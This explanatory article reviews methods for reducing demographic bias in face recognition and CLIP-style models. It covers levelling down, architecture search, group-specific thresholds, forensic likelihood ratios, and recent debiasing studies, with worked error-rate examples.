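Large networks are prone to levelling down because they fit their training pictures almost perfectly. The gap in error rates between groups is then close to zero on the training data, so requiring equal error rates there corrects almost nothing. The gap appears on new pictures, where the network has learned less about one group. Adding noise or blurring distinctions can narrow it, since a classifier that guesses at random treats every group equally. But to reduce the worse-off group's errors, the network has to learn more about that group, so Zietlow and colleagues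 recommend collecting more data on it and judging a model by its highest group error rate.

The instruction a developer gives the software can also cause levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) says developers usually instruct it to make the groups equal while keeping as much accuracy as possible. If the model already does as well as it can on the worse-off group, it can only make the groups equal by doing worse on the better-off group.

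*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) discusses methods with the stricter aim of narrowing the gap between groups without lowering any group's performance. It gives the example of healthcare, where making a model less accurate to make it fairer would conflict with the duties to benefit patients and avoid harming them. One such method lets the model pass uncertain cases to a person. This prevents some of the model's errors, but the person may also make more mistakes about some groups than others.

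### Searching for a fairer network

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, tested whether the design of a face recognition network affects its bias. They trained 29 existing designs with various settings on data with equal numbers of men and women, for a total of 355 training runs. For each test photograph, they counted an error if the photograph with the closest embedding showed a different person.

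The most accurate designs were not reliably the fairest. Among networks with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error rate and gender gap was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on the larger VGGFace2 dataset. The researchers then started from the most accurate design, DPN, and used a program to search 729 variants and their training settings for networks that were both accurate and fair.

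The table shows error rates on VGGFace2, calculated from the paper's averages and ratios assuming the test had equal numbers of men and women. Label flipping is an older debiasing method that deliberately mislabels some training photographs of the advantaged group.

| Network | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPN | 5.9% | 2.1% | 3.8 points |
| Design found by the search | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.0 points |
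| Same design with label flipping | 5.8% | 4.1% | 1.7 points |

The search reduced the error rate for women and barely raised it for men. Label flipping narrowed the gap further but raised the error rate for both. The gain from the search is uncertain because the paper gives two average error rates for DPN. The table uses 3.98%, which fits the paper's other figures better. If the other figure, 3.56%, is correct, DPN's error rate for women is 5.3% and the search barely improved on it.

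The paper's strongest fairness result also depends on label flipping. The paper measures the fairness gap by how many strangers' photographs were closer than the right person's. For one design trained on CelebA, flipping cut this gap from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised the overall error rate from 3.25% to 5.20%. For two other designs, flipping more than doubled the gap and roughly tripled or quadrupled the error rate.

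The search considered only gender, but Dooley and colleagues also tested the new networks on photographs labelled by race. No standard design beat them on both accuracy and fairness. The experiments took 88,493 hours on graphics cards, or about ten years on a single card.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A face recognition system could equalise false matches without any retraining by using a different threshold for each group. For every group *g*, the developer would choose a threshold *t_g* so that

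P(score ≥ t_g | two different people from group g) = f,

where *f* is the same false match rate for everyone. If similarity scores for different people follow the same bell curve in two groups, but average 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 give equal rates. Compared with a threshold of 0.8 for everyone, this lowers the false match rate of the worse-off group and leaves the other group's rate alone.

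Setting a higher match threshold for one group causes more missed matches in that group. In the UK police test, at a threshold high enough to eliminate false matches, the system missed more Black people than white or Asian people. Separate thresholds can therefore replace a gap in false matches with a gap in missed ones.

A deployed system usually can't make group-specific adjustments because, as NIST notes, it has no way to adapt to the person in the photograph. A CCTV image comes with no record of the person's group. Software could guess the group, but it would sometimes guess wrong, and people of mixed ancestry may fit no group. Treating people differently by race could also break discrimination law.

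The right thresholds also depend on the system and on how people are grouped. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system's false match rate was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces as for white faces, while the rate for Black faces was at the median. Raising the threshold only for Black people would not have addressed the largest disparity.

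Forensic examiners have more freedom, because they study individual cases and can take a person's group into account. They can express a match as a likelihood ratio:

P(score | same person) / P(score | different people).

A ratio of 1,000 means the score is 1,000 times more likely if the photographs show the same person than if they show different people. The forensic study compared ratios based on everyone's scores with ratios based on each group's own scores. On one set of good-quality photographs, false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 6 to 19, but the choice of method shifted the ratios for true matches by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.3 between groups. The method made little difference because scores for the same person were far from scores for different people. It could matter more for blurred images, where the scores overlap.

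### Face recognition results from 2025 and 2026

Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseFace*, change how a system compares faces, without retraining the network. Photographs of one person produce a cluster of embeddings, and the researchers found that how tightly these clusters are packed varies between demographic groups. Ordinary cosine similarity ignores this. DenseFace treats each cluster as a probability distribution in which the density at an embedding *x* is proportional to

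exp(κ μ · x),

where *μ* is the centre of the cluster and *κ* is larger for tighter clusters. The same distance from the centre is therefore stronger evidence of a different person when the cluster is tight.

The method reportedly reduced racial bias consistently in several strong networks while preserving accuracy. The worst-off group's error may not have fallen, however, because overall accuracy can stay the same when accuracy rises for one group and drops for another.

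Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, retrain the network and focus on the rare pairs of different people with very high similarity scores. These pairs cause false matches, so groups can have different false match rates even if balancing the training data brings their average scores together. Suppose that scores for different people are normally distributed with an average of 0.3 in both groups, and standard deviations of 0.10 in the first and 0.12 in the second. At a threshold of 0.8, the first group has a false match in 1 of 3.5 million comparisons and the second in 1 of about 65,000, which is 54 times as many.

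Their method takes people's groups into account when selecting which pairs of faces the network sees together in training. It improved fairness more than balanced data did, and the researchers call its overall accuracy competitive. These results are evidence of a smaller gap between groups but, as with DenseFace, they do not show whether the worst-off group has fewer errors than before.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) used NIST data to follow eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software. It calculated the ratios of false match rates between West Africans and Eastern Europeans, women and men, and people over 65 and people aged 20 to 35. Toshiba, ROC and Idemia, which supplies the UK police's replacement algorithm, reduced all three ratios over time. SenseTime's ratios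 grew, and the other four companies had mixed results.

The ratio between two groups' error rates can also grow while both rates fall. If the rates fall from 2% and 4% to 0.5% and 2%, the ratio doubles, but the worse-off group's error rate halves. The federation found that some companies' ratios had risen even though the difference in percentage points had shrunk. The trends in the ratios therefore do not show which companies reduced the false match rate for the worst-off group.

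In March 2025, the top-performing algorithm still wrongly matched about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, 358 times its rate for East European men aged 35 to 50. The exact ratio is uncertain because narrow groups have fewer photographs and some photographs may be labeled with the wrong name. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that the racial difference in practice is a factor of about 1.5, but the company has an interest in reporting a low figure.

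### Debiasing CLIP

CLIP can pick up bias in the part that processes images, the part that processes text, or both, because it trains the two together. For each photograph in a batch, the model has to pick out the right caption, and for each caption the right photograph. Girrbach and colleagues give the loss as

L = (L_image-to-text + L_text-to-image) / 2.

*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) debiases each part of the CLIP model separately to find out which contributes more to the gender gap in CLIP's accuracy. One of its methods is counterfactual data augmentation, which language researchers also use. In the first of two tests, debiasing only the image part eliminated the gap and gave the highest average accuracy in the comparison, about 96%. Since both genders had this accuracy, it must have risen for the gender that was worse off, so the gap did not close only because accuracy fell for the other.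 In the second test, a gap of 0.08 remained.

The same approach does not suit every model. In PaliGemma 2, a newer vision-language model, debiasing the text part worked best and left a gap of 0.01. A developer has to test both the text and image parts before choosing which to change.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) deals with association bias in CLIP's image searches, using a method called DebiasLens. Its measure, Max Skew, compares each group's share of the results with its expected share:

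Max Skew = max over groups of ln(actual share / expected share).

If a search for "a clever person" returns 80% men and the expected share is 50%, Max Skew is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. An even split gives 0. DebiasLens lowered Max Skew about as much as the best earlier methods, and it did not need training pictures labelled by gender or age.

Max Skew does not measure errors, so the result cannot show whether the worst-off group's error fell. A search could return equal numbers of men and women and still include more irrelevant pictures of women. The researchers also applied the method to larger vision-language models that answer questions about pictures, and general performance declined gradually as bias fell.
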